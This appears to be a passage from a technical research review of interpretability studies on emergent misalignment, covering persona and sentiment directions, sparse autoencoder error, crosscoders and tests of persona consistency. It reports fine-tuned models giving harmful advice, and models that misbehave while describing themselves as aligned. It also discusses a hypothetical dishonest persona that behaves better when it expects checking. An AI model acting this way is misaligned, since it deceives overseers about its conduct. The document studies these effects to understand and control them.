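Drake and Eberstadt tested negativity more directly when they transplanted their persona direction into another model. Adding the persona direction made 3.55% of answers misaligned, while adding a sentiment direction of the same length made 0.38% misaligned, no more than without steering. The sentiment figure is 3 answers out of 800, so the true rate could be somewhat higher, but it is unlikely to exceed about 1.1%.

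This is good evidence that the persona direction isn't just a sentiment direction. It is weaker evidence if the sentiment direction didn't point towards negative feeling or didn't make the answers noticeably more negative. Steering vectors of equal length don't necessarily have an equal effect on the text, and Drake and Eberstadt chose the strength from the range in which the persona direction works. The control would be much stronger if a judge rated the steered answers for sentiment and the sentiment steering was increased until its answers were as negative as the persona-steered ones.

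*Intrinsic Guardrails*, a paper by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026, reports a large effect from a direction that sounds similar. The researchers mapped directions for personality traits, including the Big Five (a standard set of personality dimensions) and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and for model behaviours such as evil and sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions hardly changed when fine-tuning made a model misaligned. The researchers also constructed a Semantic Valence Vector to isolate social valence, roughly how good or bad a trait is in dealings with other people.

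Ablating either this vector or the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying either one lowered it below 3%. Vectors taken from the chat model before the harmful fine-tuning also controlled misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

The sign of the effect is puzzling because, on the simple persona account, removing an evil direction should make a model better behaved, as it did in several of the ablation studies. A vector that accidentally points the wrong way wouldn't explain the ablation result, because projection removes the same component whichever way the vector points. A more likely explanation is that the model normally sits on the good side of the axis, as suggested earlier for Olmo, which got worse when researchers ablated the insecure-code direction. Ablation would then move the model towards evil, and amplification would move it further away, provided that amplification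 scales up the component already present. Measuring that component in the fine-tuned models would test this.

If the explanation is right, the valence direction normally protects the model, and its strong effect doesn't show that fine-tuning causes misalignment by moving the model along it. But a broad good-to-bad axis can still control misalignment about as well as a vector named after a character trait. Aneja and colleagues treat the "evil" vector as one of the directions that isolate social valence, so much of what researchers attribute to an evil persona could come from this axis.

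The valence result and the sentiment control are compatible if social valence and sentiment are different things, which they probably are. A sad poem has negative sentiment but isn't unkind to anyone, and a fraudster can be cheerful while harming people. Together, the two studies suggest that hostility towards others is a serious candidate for explaining emergent misalignment, and a better one than negative sentiment alone.

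### Removing the overlap between two directions

Researchers could separate the persona direction from negativity by splitting it into two parts, a procedure called orthogonalisation. Let p be a persona vector and n a negativity vector, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6. Then

$$p = 0.6\,n + 0.8\,r$$

where r is a vector of length 1 at right angles to n. The remainder, p − 0.6n, has length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. By squared length, 36% of the persona vector lies along negativity and 64% doesn't.

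Steering with 10 units of p adds 6 units of n and 8 units of r. A fair test would add 10p, 10n and 10r in separate runs, so that the amount of steering is equal in each direction. It would also add 6n and 8r in separate runs, to match the amounts that 10p contains. If 8r produced nearly as much misalignment as 10p and 6n produced very little, negativity would hardly matter. If 10r produced misalignment but 8r didn't, the extra 2 units would account for the difference. If neither 6n nor 8r did much alone but 10p did, the effect would depend on the combination or on passing a threshold.

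The length of each part is a poor guide to its effect on misalignment. Suppose the cosine were 0.2, so that negativity made up 4% of the persona vector's squared length. Adding 10 units of p would then add 2 units of n and 9.8 of r. If each unit of n raised misalignment by 1 percentage point and each unit of r by 0.1, the negativity part would add 2 points and the remainder about 1. Negativity would cause about two thirds of the increase, despite its small share of the squared length, because later layers respond ten times as strongly to each unit of it.

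In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) extracted three directions for supportive behaviour: acknowledging feelings, interpreting a situation and asking questions. Prompts that assigned the model a persona changed its empathy scores considerably, but these three directions accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of the resulting shift in activations. That 3% might cause much of the change in empathy, or the other 97% might cause most of it. Finding out would require intervening on each part.

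#### Where orthogonalisation goes wrong

The overlap depends on how researchers measure it. Drake and Eberstadt found a raw cosine of 0.57 between their financial and sports directions, close to the 0.6 in the example. After they corrected for uneven variation in the activations, it fell to 0.04. Subtracting the raw overlap would have removed a large part of each vector, and that part may reflect the general shape of the activations more than anything the two kinds of misalignment share.

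It also matters which vector loses the overlap. If a researcher removes the negativity component from p and the persona component from n, the two remainders have a cosine of −0.6, so they overlap as much as before but with the opposite sign. In general, for an original cosine of c,

$$\frac{(p - c\,n)\cdot(n - c\,p)}{1-c^2} = \frac{-c\,(1-c^2)}{1-c^2} = -c$$

Ha and colleagues removed from each of their three vectors the part it shared with the other two, which changed most of the cosines between them. In Llama, the cosine between the vectors for interpreting and asking questions went from −0.45 to +0.45. To test whether a persona direction p needs negativity, a researcher should leave the negativity direction n unchanged and subtract the shared component only from p.

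Even vectors at exact right angles can affect the same behaviour. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), steering one personality trait consistently changed others even after the researchers had removed all linear overlap, and strict orthogonalisation sometimes weakened the steering. Ha and colleagues tested two directions that were already nearly at right angles, and steering towards questions still reduced acknowledgement of feelings in all three of their models. They suggest that questions may have replaced acknowledgements in the answers. Similarly, a persona vector with its negativity removed could still make answers sound negative if it made the model describe harmful plans. Researchers therefore need to measure the tone of the steered answers as well as the angle between the vectors.

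### Whether negativity is part of the persona

Removing negativity also raises a conceptual problem, because an evil character is negative by nature: wanting to hurt people is a negative attitude towards them. Subtracting negativity may therefore remove part of what makes the persona evil. If what remained no longer misaligned the model, a defender of the persona account could say that the subtraction had destroyed the persona.

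The objection is fair, but it only applies if the remainder fails to misalign the model. If the remainder did misalign the model, and the model's answers sounded no more negative than usual, negativity couldn't be the explanation. The test can therefore provide strong evidence for the persona account but only weak evidence against it. The objection is also much stronger for hostility than for gloom, because a villain has to be hostile in some sense but doesn't have to be in a bad mood.

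Choosing characters in which harm and mood come apart would avoid most of the difficulty. A researcher could describe four kinds of speaker: a cheerful poisoner, a gloomy poisoner, a cheerful doctor and a gloomy doctor. To keep vocabulary from deciding the result, the model could read the same answer after each description, as in Nadaf's comparison of reckless and careful speakers. With H for harmful, S for safe, C for cheerful and G for gloomy, the mean activations give two vectors:

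$$v_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12\big[(\bar h_{HC} - \bar h_{SC}) + (\bar h_{HG} - \bar h_{SG})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{gloom}} = \tfrac12\big[(\bar h_{HG} - \bar h_{HC}) + (\bar h_{SG} - \bar h_{SC})\big]$$

Each mood appears equally often among the harmful and safe speakers, so the harm vector no longer includes an average difference in mood. The researcher could then reset each vector in an emergently misaligned model to its original value. If resetting the harm vector removed the misalignment and resetting the gloom vector didn't, negative sentiment would be a poor explanation for the misalignment.

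A first version of this test needs no steering or training, only a record of latent #10's activation on three texts, which are a passage about a courteous poisoner, a passage about a foul-mouthed but kind nurse, and a coroner's report of a killing. The latent should respond most to the poisoner if it represents harmful characters, to the nurse if it represents toxic language, and to the coroner's report if it represents violent subjects.

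The same design works for training data. Each of four models would be trained on one kind of medical advice, which would be wrong and cheerful, wrong and gloomy, correct and cheerful, or correct and gloomy. If negativity drives emergent misalignment, the gloomy but correct advice should cause some of it, and the cheerful but wrong advice should cause little. If harmful intent drives it, cheerfulness should make no difference. The judge would need checking first, because it may rate a cheerful recommendation to take an overdose as less harmful than a grim one. Rewriting a sample of answers in the opposite tone and scoring them again would show how much tone alone changes the score.

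## What the sparse autoencoder leaves out

Whatever a persona latent represents, resetting or zeroing it changes only the part of an activation that the SAE's dictionary can describe. The rest is the reconstruction error, and fine-tuning can change that too. When the original and the fine-tuned model read the same text, the difference between their residual streams at a token has a latent part and an error part:

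$$h^{(1)} - h^{(0)} = \underbrace{\sum_i \big(a_i^{(1)} - a_i^{(0)}\big)\, d_i}_{\text{latent part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon^{(1)} - \varepsilon^{(0)}}_{\text{error part}}$$

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1, 2). The latents capture (3, 1, 0) of this change. Suppose also that the later layers produce the behaviour by adding the first entry to twice the third.

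| | Whole change | Latent part | Error part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the activation | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Squared length | 14 | 10 (71%) | 4 (29%) |
| Effect on behaviour | 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |

The latents explain most of the change but less than half of its effect. SAE training mainly minimises the squared length of the error, regardless of how strongly later layers respond to each direction. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss part of what causes the behaviour. The error could also matter less than its size suggests. For example, if the behaviour depended only on the first entry, the latents would explain all of it.

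Reconstruction scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the residual stream, often at the first token. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in activations. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the SAE's error on the rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

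The gap is much smaller in many published dictionaries. The error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5% larger than the reported error in Gemma Scope, which Vetter and colleagues used for Gemma 2, and about twice the reported error in Gemma Scope 2, which they used for Gemma 3.

### Directions that fine-tuning creates

The problem is worse after fine-tuning if researchers trained the SAE beforehand, as Wang and colleagues did, because the dictionary has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning creates. Old latents that point partly the same way will capture some of the movement along the new direction, and the rest will end up in the SAE's error.

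For example, a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the new direction can reproduce at most 25% of the squared length of the movement. Researchers would see that latent's activation rise and interpret the latent using pretraining texts that may have little to do with what the model has learned. They would miss the other 75%, except for any part that other latents captured.

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their model diffing finds only existing latents that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens. This matters for the persona account because a dictionary learned before fine-tuning could not show that a character was new. Steering gives the account some independent support, since the original models respond to these directions, but it can't rule out that fine-tuning also added something new.

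*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks, including school maths and tool use. The raw activations seemed to change little, with cosine similarities above 0.96 throughout. When a pretrained SAE encoded the same activations, the cosine similarity between the latent activations before and after fine-tuning fell as low as 0.557. The pattern held for dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents.

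The raw cosine makes the change look smaller than it is, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by 20% of that length. The latent cosine may make the change look larger than it is. An SAE lets only a few latents be active at a time, so a slight change in the activation can turn one latent off and a similar one on. The low latent cosine could therefore reflect real changes that are hard to see in the raw cosine, or only a switch between similar latents.

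A mismatched SAE may also have affected one of the BLOCK-EM experiments. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their latent penalty at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it suppressed misalignment much less than at layer 20. They conclude that intermediate layers offer better control, but their last-layer SAE was trained on the base model rather than the chat model they were fine-tuning, which could explain part of the difference. They describe the mismatch as slight and cite earlier evidence that many latents keep their function between base and chat models.

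### Dictionaries trained on both models

Researchers can train a second SAE on the adapted model and compare the two dictionaries. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does this for models that learn to process images as well as text, and starts from the SAE of the original language model. The second dictionary can contain new directions, but matching its latents to the old ones takes an extra step.

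A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for both models. Each latent j has a single activation f_j, computed from both models' residual streams, and a separate decoder direction for each model. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\tilde h^{(0)} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{(0)}, \qquad \tilde h^{(1)} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{(1)}$$

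If the original model does not use a latent, training should shrink the latent's direction in that model, d_j⁽⁰⁾, to zero length. Researchers therefore look for latents whose direction is long in the fine-tuned model but close to zero length in the original, and treat these as concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

Some of these latents are artefacts, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty on each latent's activation multiplied by the combined length of its directions in the two models. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, removing its direction there can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the concept is left in the error. The crosscoder can also represent one concept with a different latent in each model. In some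 cases it had learned a base-only latent and a chat-only latent with exactly the same direction.

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They computed this ratio separately for the reconstructions and the errors, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder had assigned to the chat model alone failed the test.

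A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text and has no length penalty, largely avoided both problems. Its chat-specific latents included several for refusal and one for questions about the model's own experiences.

Even a good crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new contexts. Suppose the base model represents villains when processing novels, and the fine-tuned model also represents them when answering questions about car repair. On car-repair text, the villain latent would be active in only one model, and the crosscoder could classify it as new. The persona account depends on this distinction, which Minder and colleagues describe as an open problem.

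#### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning poses a further difficulty because it changes activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that standard crosscoders spend their limited number of active latents on common concepts that both models share, since leaving out a small, rare change barely affects the reconstruction. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and adds a loss for failing to reproduce the difference:

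$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{(1)} - h^{(0)}\big) - \sum_{j \in \text{reserved}} f_j \big(d_j^{(1)} - d_j^{(0)}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

They also trained it partly on answers written by each model, running both models on both sets of answers to make the differences easier to detect. To check for false discoveries, they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama, and no latent stood out.

Kassem and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They repeatedly found two latents of interest. One tracked refusal, so fine-tuning had changed refusal as well. Adding the other to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them. They call one such latent "toxic persona", although the words in its top examples concern sex, role-play,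 manipulation and cryptocurrency.

The original model's response to steering is better evidence for an existing persona than a dictionary trained only on that model can give, because the method could have found a direction that had no effect on the original model. But the response shows only that the original model's later layers can use the direction, not that the model ever activated it without steering.

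Subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned models worked less well than adding it to the originals. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers and does less to suppress them. Alternatively, some of the learned behaviour may pass through other latents or the crosscoder's error.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with an SAE trained on the activation change from fine-tuning, h⁽¹⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾. Anything identical in both models cancels in the subtraction, and the SAE's error is the part of the change it misses, which is the quantity of interest here. But its latents describe changes, so looking at when one activates in the original model isn't enough to interpret it.

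### Why successful steering doesn't show that a dictionary is complete

Steering with a latent adds its direction and keeps the error:

$$h' = \sum_i a_i d_i + \varepsilon + \alpha\, d$$

Substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the activation deletes the error:

$$h' = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

A dictionary can do well on steering tests and badly on substitution tests. Steering tests what one direction does while the rest of the activation stays in place, whereas substitution tests whether the latents can produce the behaviour without the reconstruction error.

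*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) studied image generators that developers had edited to remove a concept. The researchers copied latent values from the original generator into the edited one, leaving the reconstruction error untouched, and the concept came back. In one test, it came back just as well when they degraded the dictionary until it explained 47% of the variance instead of 78%. By the same logic, successful steering with latent #10 is almost no evidence about how much of GPT-4o's activations the SAE covers.

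Substituting the reconstruction removes everything the dictionary misses, whether or not fine-tuning changed it. If a misaligned model behaved better after the substitution, the cause might be general damage. To check for this, the researcher would have to make the same substitution in the original model and in one fine-tuned on good advice, and test whether those models kept their ordinary abilities.

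Researchers began to study the error itself in 2024. When Samuel Marks and colleagues traced circuits made of SAE latents, they included the error as a separate node to measure how much of an effect passed through it. Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions more than random errors of the same size did, which suggests that the error isn't harmless noise. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that much of the error can be predicted linearly from the activation. So part of the error has a regular structure, some of which could carry learned behaviour.

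### Latents that depend on the training run

An SAE starts from random values, so two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries. In five of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the latents that mattered most to the model were less likely to recur across seeds than latents picked at random. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In those five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in an SAE from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

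The dominant direction created by massive activations explains why. A small example with two entries shows how it works. Suppose the activation is (60, 0), with the large value in the first entry. One SAE could reconstruct it with two latents, each with an activation of 50:

$$50\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 50\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (60,\ 0)$$

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (60, 0) from two latents that contribute (30, 40) and (30, −40). A second SAE could reconstruct it equally well from the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each scaled by 37.5. Neither pair has to correspond to concepts. If a researcher sets the first latent in the first SAE to zero, the activation becomes (30, −40). Nothing now cancels the second latent's −40, so the model receives a large signal it would never otherwise have. This does a lot of damage, which makes the ablated latent look important.

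In the models where Delisle and Tan tested this explanation, the broken cancellation accounted for 88–100% of the damage from ablating top-ranked latents. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards raised the recurrence rate of top-50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving latents that overlap with the dominant direction out of the ranking worked about as well and needed no retraining.

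How much this distortion matters for persona latents depends on how researchers chose them. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues looked for latents that became more active under fine-tuning and then produced misalignment when added. Adding a latent that only helps to rebuild a massive activation is unlikely to make a model give misaligned advice, such as to rob a bank. The distortion is a more serious risk when researchers rank latents by the effect of setting them to zero.

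The type of ablation matters too. When Delisle and Tan replaced each latent's activation in GPT-2 with other values it normally takes when active, 83% of the top 50 recurred even without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did. The GPT-2 result is another reason to reset a persona latent to its original value instead of zeroing it.

How many latents recur also depends on the model and the training objective. With BatchTopK SAEs, 33% of the top 50 latents recurred in Qwen2.5-7B, 62% in Llama-3.1-8B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. With an L1 penalty, at least 95% recurred in every model. In the crosscoder results, by contrast, the L1 penalty caused the artefacts and BatchTopK largely removed them. The two studies measure different things, so their results can both be correct, but changing the objective may replace one artefact with another.

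Crosscoders are also unstable in this way. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4% of a crosscoder's top 50 latents recurred. This rose to 83 to 93% when the researchers removed the dominant direction from both inputs.

#### Whether an ablation carries over

Two latents with closely matching directions may behave differently because they can be active on different tokens. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested this by ablating a latent from one SAE, separately ablating its best match from an SAE with another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

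Li sampled 640 latents in each of three settings and matched each one in four other SAEs. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when he shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions, so the passes weren't due to chance. A simple formula gives the mismatch at the layer where the ablation takes place:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\, r\, c\, \rho$$

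Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. With r = 1, c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.56, well above the 0.25 that Li allows. Although the directions in this example are close, the two ablations would have noticeably different effects at that layer.

Li studied image encoders, so the percentages may not apply to language models, but the test would be easy to adapt. Latent #10 comes from a single SAE. Training a second SAE for GPT-4o from another seed would show whether a similar latent appears and whether subtracting it also suppresses misalignment.

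The overlap between Vetter and colleagues' latents and those of Arditi and Chen doesn't rule out seed effects. For Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had published, so two searches of the same dictionaries found some of the same latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's evidence is more independent, because they used a different SAE for Llama, at a different layer, and still found latents that control misalignment. Persona vectors avoid the problem because computing them doesn't require a dictionary. The broad claim that some directions can control misalignment is therefore fairly safe from seed effects, but claims about a particular latent, or about how many latents contribute to that control, are less safe.

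### Restoring the latents and the error separately

An SAE splits an activation h into a reconstruction ĥ, built from its latents, and an error ε, so that h = ĥ + ε. Cross-model patching can show how much of a learned behaviour passes through each part. While both models read the same text, the researcher resets either ĥ or ε in the fine-tuned model to its value in the original model and leaves the other part unchanged.

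| Restored to its original value | Activation passed to the fine-tuned model's later layers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ĥ⁽¹⁾ + ε⁽¹⁾ |
| Persona latents only | ĥ⁽¹⁾ with those latents reset, + ε⁽¹⁾ |
| All latents | ĥ⁽⁰⁾ + ε⁽¹⁾ |
| Error only | ĥ⁽¹⁾ + ε⁽⁰⁾ |
| Everything | ĥ⁽⁰⁾ + ε⁽⁰⁾ |

The researcher then lets the model answer and measures misalignment in each condition. If restoring all the latents removes nearly as much misalignment as restoring the full activation, the dictionary captures what matters for the behaviour at that layer. The gap between restoring the persona latents and restoring all of them shows how much of the behaviour passes through latents not linked to a persona. If restoring the error alone removes much of the misalignment, a list of named latents is an incomplete explanation, even if the names are accurate.

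No published study appears to have done this for emergent misalignment or any other persona behaviour. Minder and colleagues came closest, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's later layers, replacing either the reconstruction or the error with the chat model's. They measured how far the hybrid's next-word probabilities were from the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

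Over whole answers, supplying the chat model's reconstruction reduced the divergence by 59%, and supplying only its error reduced it slightly more. Near the start of the answers, the reconstruction reduced it by 78%, and the error performed more than twice as badly. The dictionary thus captured much of what shapes the opening of an answer but missed a good deal of what matters later.

The two reductions over whole answers add up to more than 100%, so neither is a share of the chat model's behaviour. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so closing half of that difference removes about three quarters of the divergence. The percentages therefore overstate how much of the difference each part accounts for. The result still shows that the error can matter about as much as everything the dictionary describes.

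It is unclear whether the same would hold for emergent misalignment. Chat training changes a model far more than a few thousand examples of bad advice do. The KV-cache experiments suggest that much of the misalignment is in place before the answer begins, and Minder and colleagues' latents did best at the opening of an answer. But if Kassem and colleagues are right about narrow fine-tuning, dictionaries are especially likely to miss small changes like these.

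The experiment would need a random vector of the same length as ε⁽¹⁾ − ε⁽⁰⁾ as a control, and the reverse swap into the original model. Repeating the split with SAEs trained from several seeds would show whether the result depends on one dictionary. The result may depend less on the seed than results for single latents do, because researchers cited by Delisle and Tan found that sets of latents span similar spaces across seeds even when the individual latents differ.

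The BLOCK-EM model whose misalignment returned would be a good first model to test, since restoring its whole layer-20 activation removed the misalignment. Restoring the latents and the reconstruction error separately at that layer would show how much of the returned misalignment BLOCK-EM could have prevented with any choice of latents.

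## Whether a persona predicts behaviour better than separate features

Researchers could have a complete list of the latents relevant to a model's misalignment, perhaps including latents for villains, sarcasm and refusal, and still not know whether the word "persona" adds anything to that list. One way to find out is to compare how well different descriptions of the model predict its behaviour.

A model's internal state can be described by a persona score, a list of latent activations, or the full residual stream. A persona score is a single number, such as the residual stream's component along a persona vector, while a list of latent activations might have ten entries or thousands. Each description has to predict the model's answers to new prompts, and also how those answers change under interventions that weren't used to fit the prediction.

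### When one number can stand in for many

A persona score lumps together many different states of the network, since a model could reach the same score through a villain latent or a sarcasm latent. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define when such a summary is legitimate. Let L be the detailed system and H the simpler description. One function, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

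$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

If we intervene on the detailed system, run it, and translate the result into the terms of the simpler description, we must get the same answer as when we translate the intervention first and then run the simpler description.

One of their examples is a small network. Part of it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

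Both units are 0 when the inputs match. When the inputs differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. The later layers use only the sum of the two units, so changing (1, 0) to (0, 1) doesn't change the output. "The inputs differ" is therefore a valid higher-level variable that the network can represent in two interchangeable ways.

The summary works only for states that the network can reach. If a researcher forced both units to 1, which no input can do, the sum would be 2, and the higher-level variable would no longer predict the output. A persona score could likewise predict behaviour within the range that fine-tuning produces but fail to do so under strong steering.

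To count as a valid variable, a persona score must have the same effect on behaviour however the researcher raises it. Whether it meets this condition depends on how finely we describe the behaviour. Two latents might raise the misalignment rate by the same amount, one by causing fraud and the other by causing insults. The score would then be a valid predictor of the rate but not of the kind of misbehaviour.

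### Why a cruder description can predict better

Researchers compute both the persona score and the latents from the full activation, so with unlimited data the full activation would predict behaviour at least as well as either. But studies of emergent misalignment have only tens of fine-tuned models, so this may not hold in practice.

Suppose a researcher predicts the misalignment rates of fine-tuned models from k measurements, using ordinary linear regression on n models. If the noise in each rate has standard deviation σ, estimating the k weights adds roughly σ²k/n to the average squared error. Leaving out relevant measurements adds another error, b².

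Suppose the noise is 10 percentage points and there are 40 models. Estimating weights for ten latents then adds 100 × 10/40 = 25 to the expected squared error, while using one persona score adds 2.5 + b², where b is the error from what the score leaves out. The persona score predicts better if b is less than about 4.7 points. With 1,000 models, the added errors are 1 and 0.1 + b², so b must be less than about 1 point. Only the number of models differs between the two cases. The persona score may predict better with 40 models only because one weight is easier to estimate than ten, so its better predictions don't show that the persona is more fundamental than the latents.

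### A straight line between domains

Some of the best evidence for a persona level involves no internal measurements. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the LoRA rank and other settings. For each finished model, they measured how often the trait appeared in the training domain and in other domains. They then applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The transformed rates fell close to a straight line:

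$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² (1 is perfect prediction) of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice.

A single persona score would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose each model has a score s, each domain d has a sensitivity k_d and a threshold c_d, and chance variation between answers follows a normal curve. The trait then appears in domain d at the rate

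$$p_d = \Phi(k_d\, s - c_d)$$

Solving for s in one domain and substituting it into the other gives a straight line with slope k_out/k_in. With a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −1, a model that gave unsafe answers 50% of the time in training would give them 16% of the time elsewhere, and a model at 84% in training would reach about 34% elsewhere.

But any single quantity that varies across the models, including the amount of training, would also produce a line. For example, a habit of giving bad medical advice and a separate habit of giving bad DIY advice would do so if both grew steadily with training. John Miller and colleagues had earlier found such lines for the accuracy of classifiers, and nobody explains those lines with personas.

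The slope also depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. From medical to DIY advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the later layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice domains. So two models can give bad medical advice equally often but differ in how often they give bad DIY advice, which a single score with fixed sensitivities can't explain.

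The persona account could still be right if training the last layers teaches some of the narrow behaviour directly, without the persona. That is plausible, but describing the behaviour would then take two numbers, one for the persona and one for the narrow habit. For sycophancy, the rates inside and outside the training domain were nearly equal whichever layers were trained, so one number may be enough for some traits but not others.

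### Models that act badly and describe themselves as good

A model with a malicious character should give bad answers at a predictable rate and also change in other ways, such as describing itself differently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets, then gave each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

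| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answers, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The last column counts a question as harmful if any of ten answers was harmful, so it overstates how often the models misbehave. The models still differed very clearly in how they described themselves. Those trained on financial, sports and medical advice changed in a way that their training topics don't explain, as we would expect if several traits belonged to one character. Those trained on code, legal and security advice also misbehaved, but consistently chose the aligned description.

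A second test split the models the same way. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The financial-advice model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its harmful answers 14% of the time and its harmless ones 97%.

Perhaps the second group has learned a dishonest character, which would claim to be good. That would be consistent with the persona account, but if a malicious persona can either admit or deny being malicious, knowing that a model has one doesn't predict how the model will describe itself. It would also be unclear why bad legal advice produces a character that lies about being malicious, while bad medical advice produces one that admits it. A dishonest character should behave better when it expects someone to check its answers, so comparing harmful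 answers with and without that expectation would test the idea.

Two numbers describe the results more simply, one for harmful behaviour and one for self-description. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular in every model. This explains how one trait can change without the other, but not why both changed together in three of the six models, since the angle was about the same in all six. The difference must lie in how far training moved each model along each direction.

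### Misbehaviour profiles

Steering tests more directly whether the latents are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues found that steering with different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour, so the latents can't be treated as interchangeable parts of one persona score when predicting which kind will follow. No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of a single latent.

The mismatch with single latents is less damaging to the persona account than it sounds. A character could consist of several latents that always rise in the same proportions. The fine-tuned models would then resemble one another but not any one latent. If s_m is the strength of the persona in model m and u is the character's profile across different kinds of misbehaviour, each model's profile would be

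$$y_m = s_m\, u$$

at least for moderate strengths. Every profile would be a scaled copy of the same one. If training on different data raises the latents in different proportions, the profiles will differ in shape as well as size:

$$y_m = \sum_i w_{m,i}\, u_i$$

Here u_i is the profile that latent i produces, and w_{m,i} is its contribution in model m. The models of Weckauff and colleagues don't fit the first equation, because self-description and harmful behaviour varied independently.

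But the second equation is easy to fit. With ten latents and eight kinds of misbehaviour, a researcher who chooses the weights freely can probably match almost any profile. A real test would fix the weights beforehand, by multiplying each latent's measured rise by its effect per unit under weak steering. If the predicted profile still matched, the list of latents would explain something that a single score can't.

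### How much persona directions overlap

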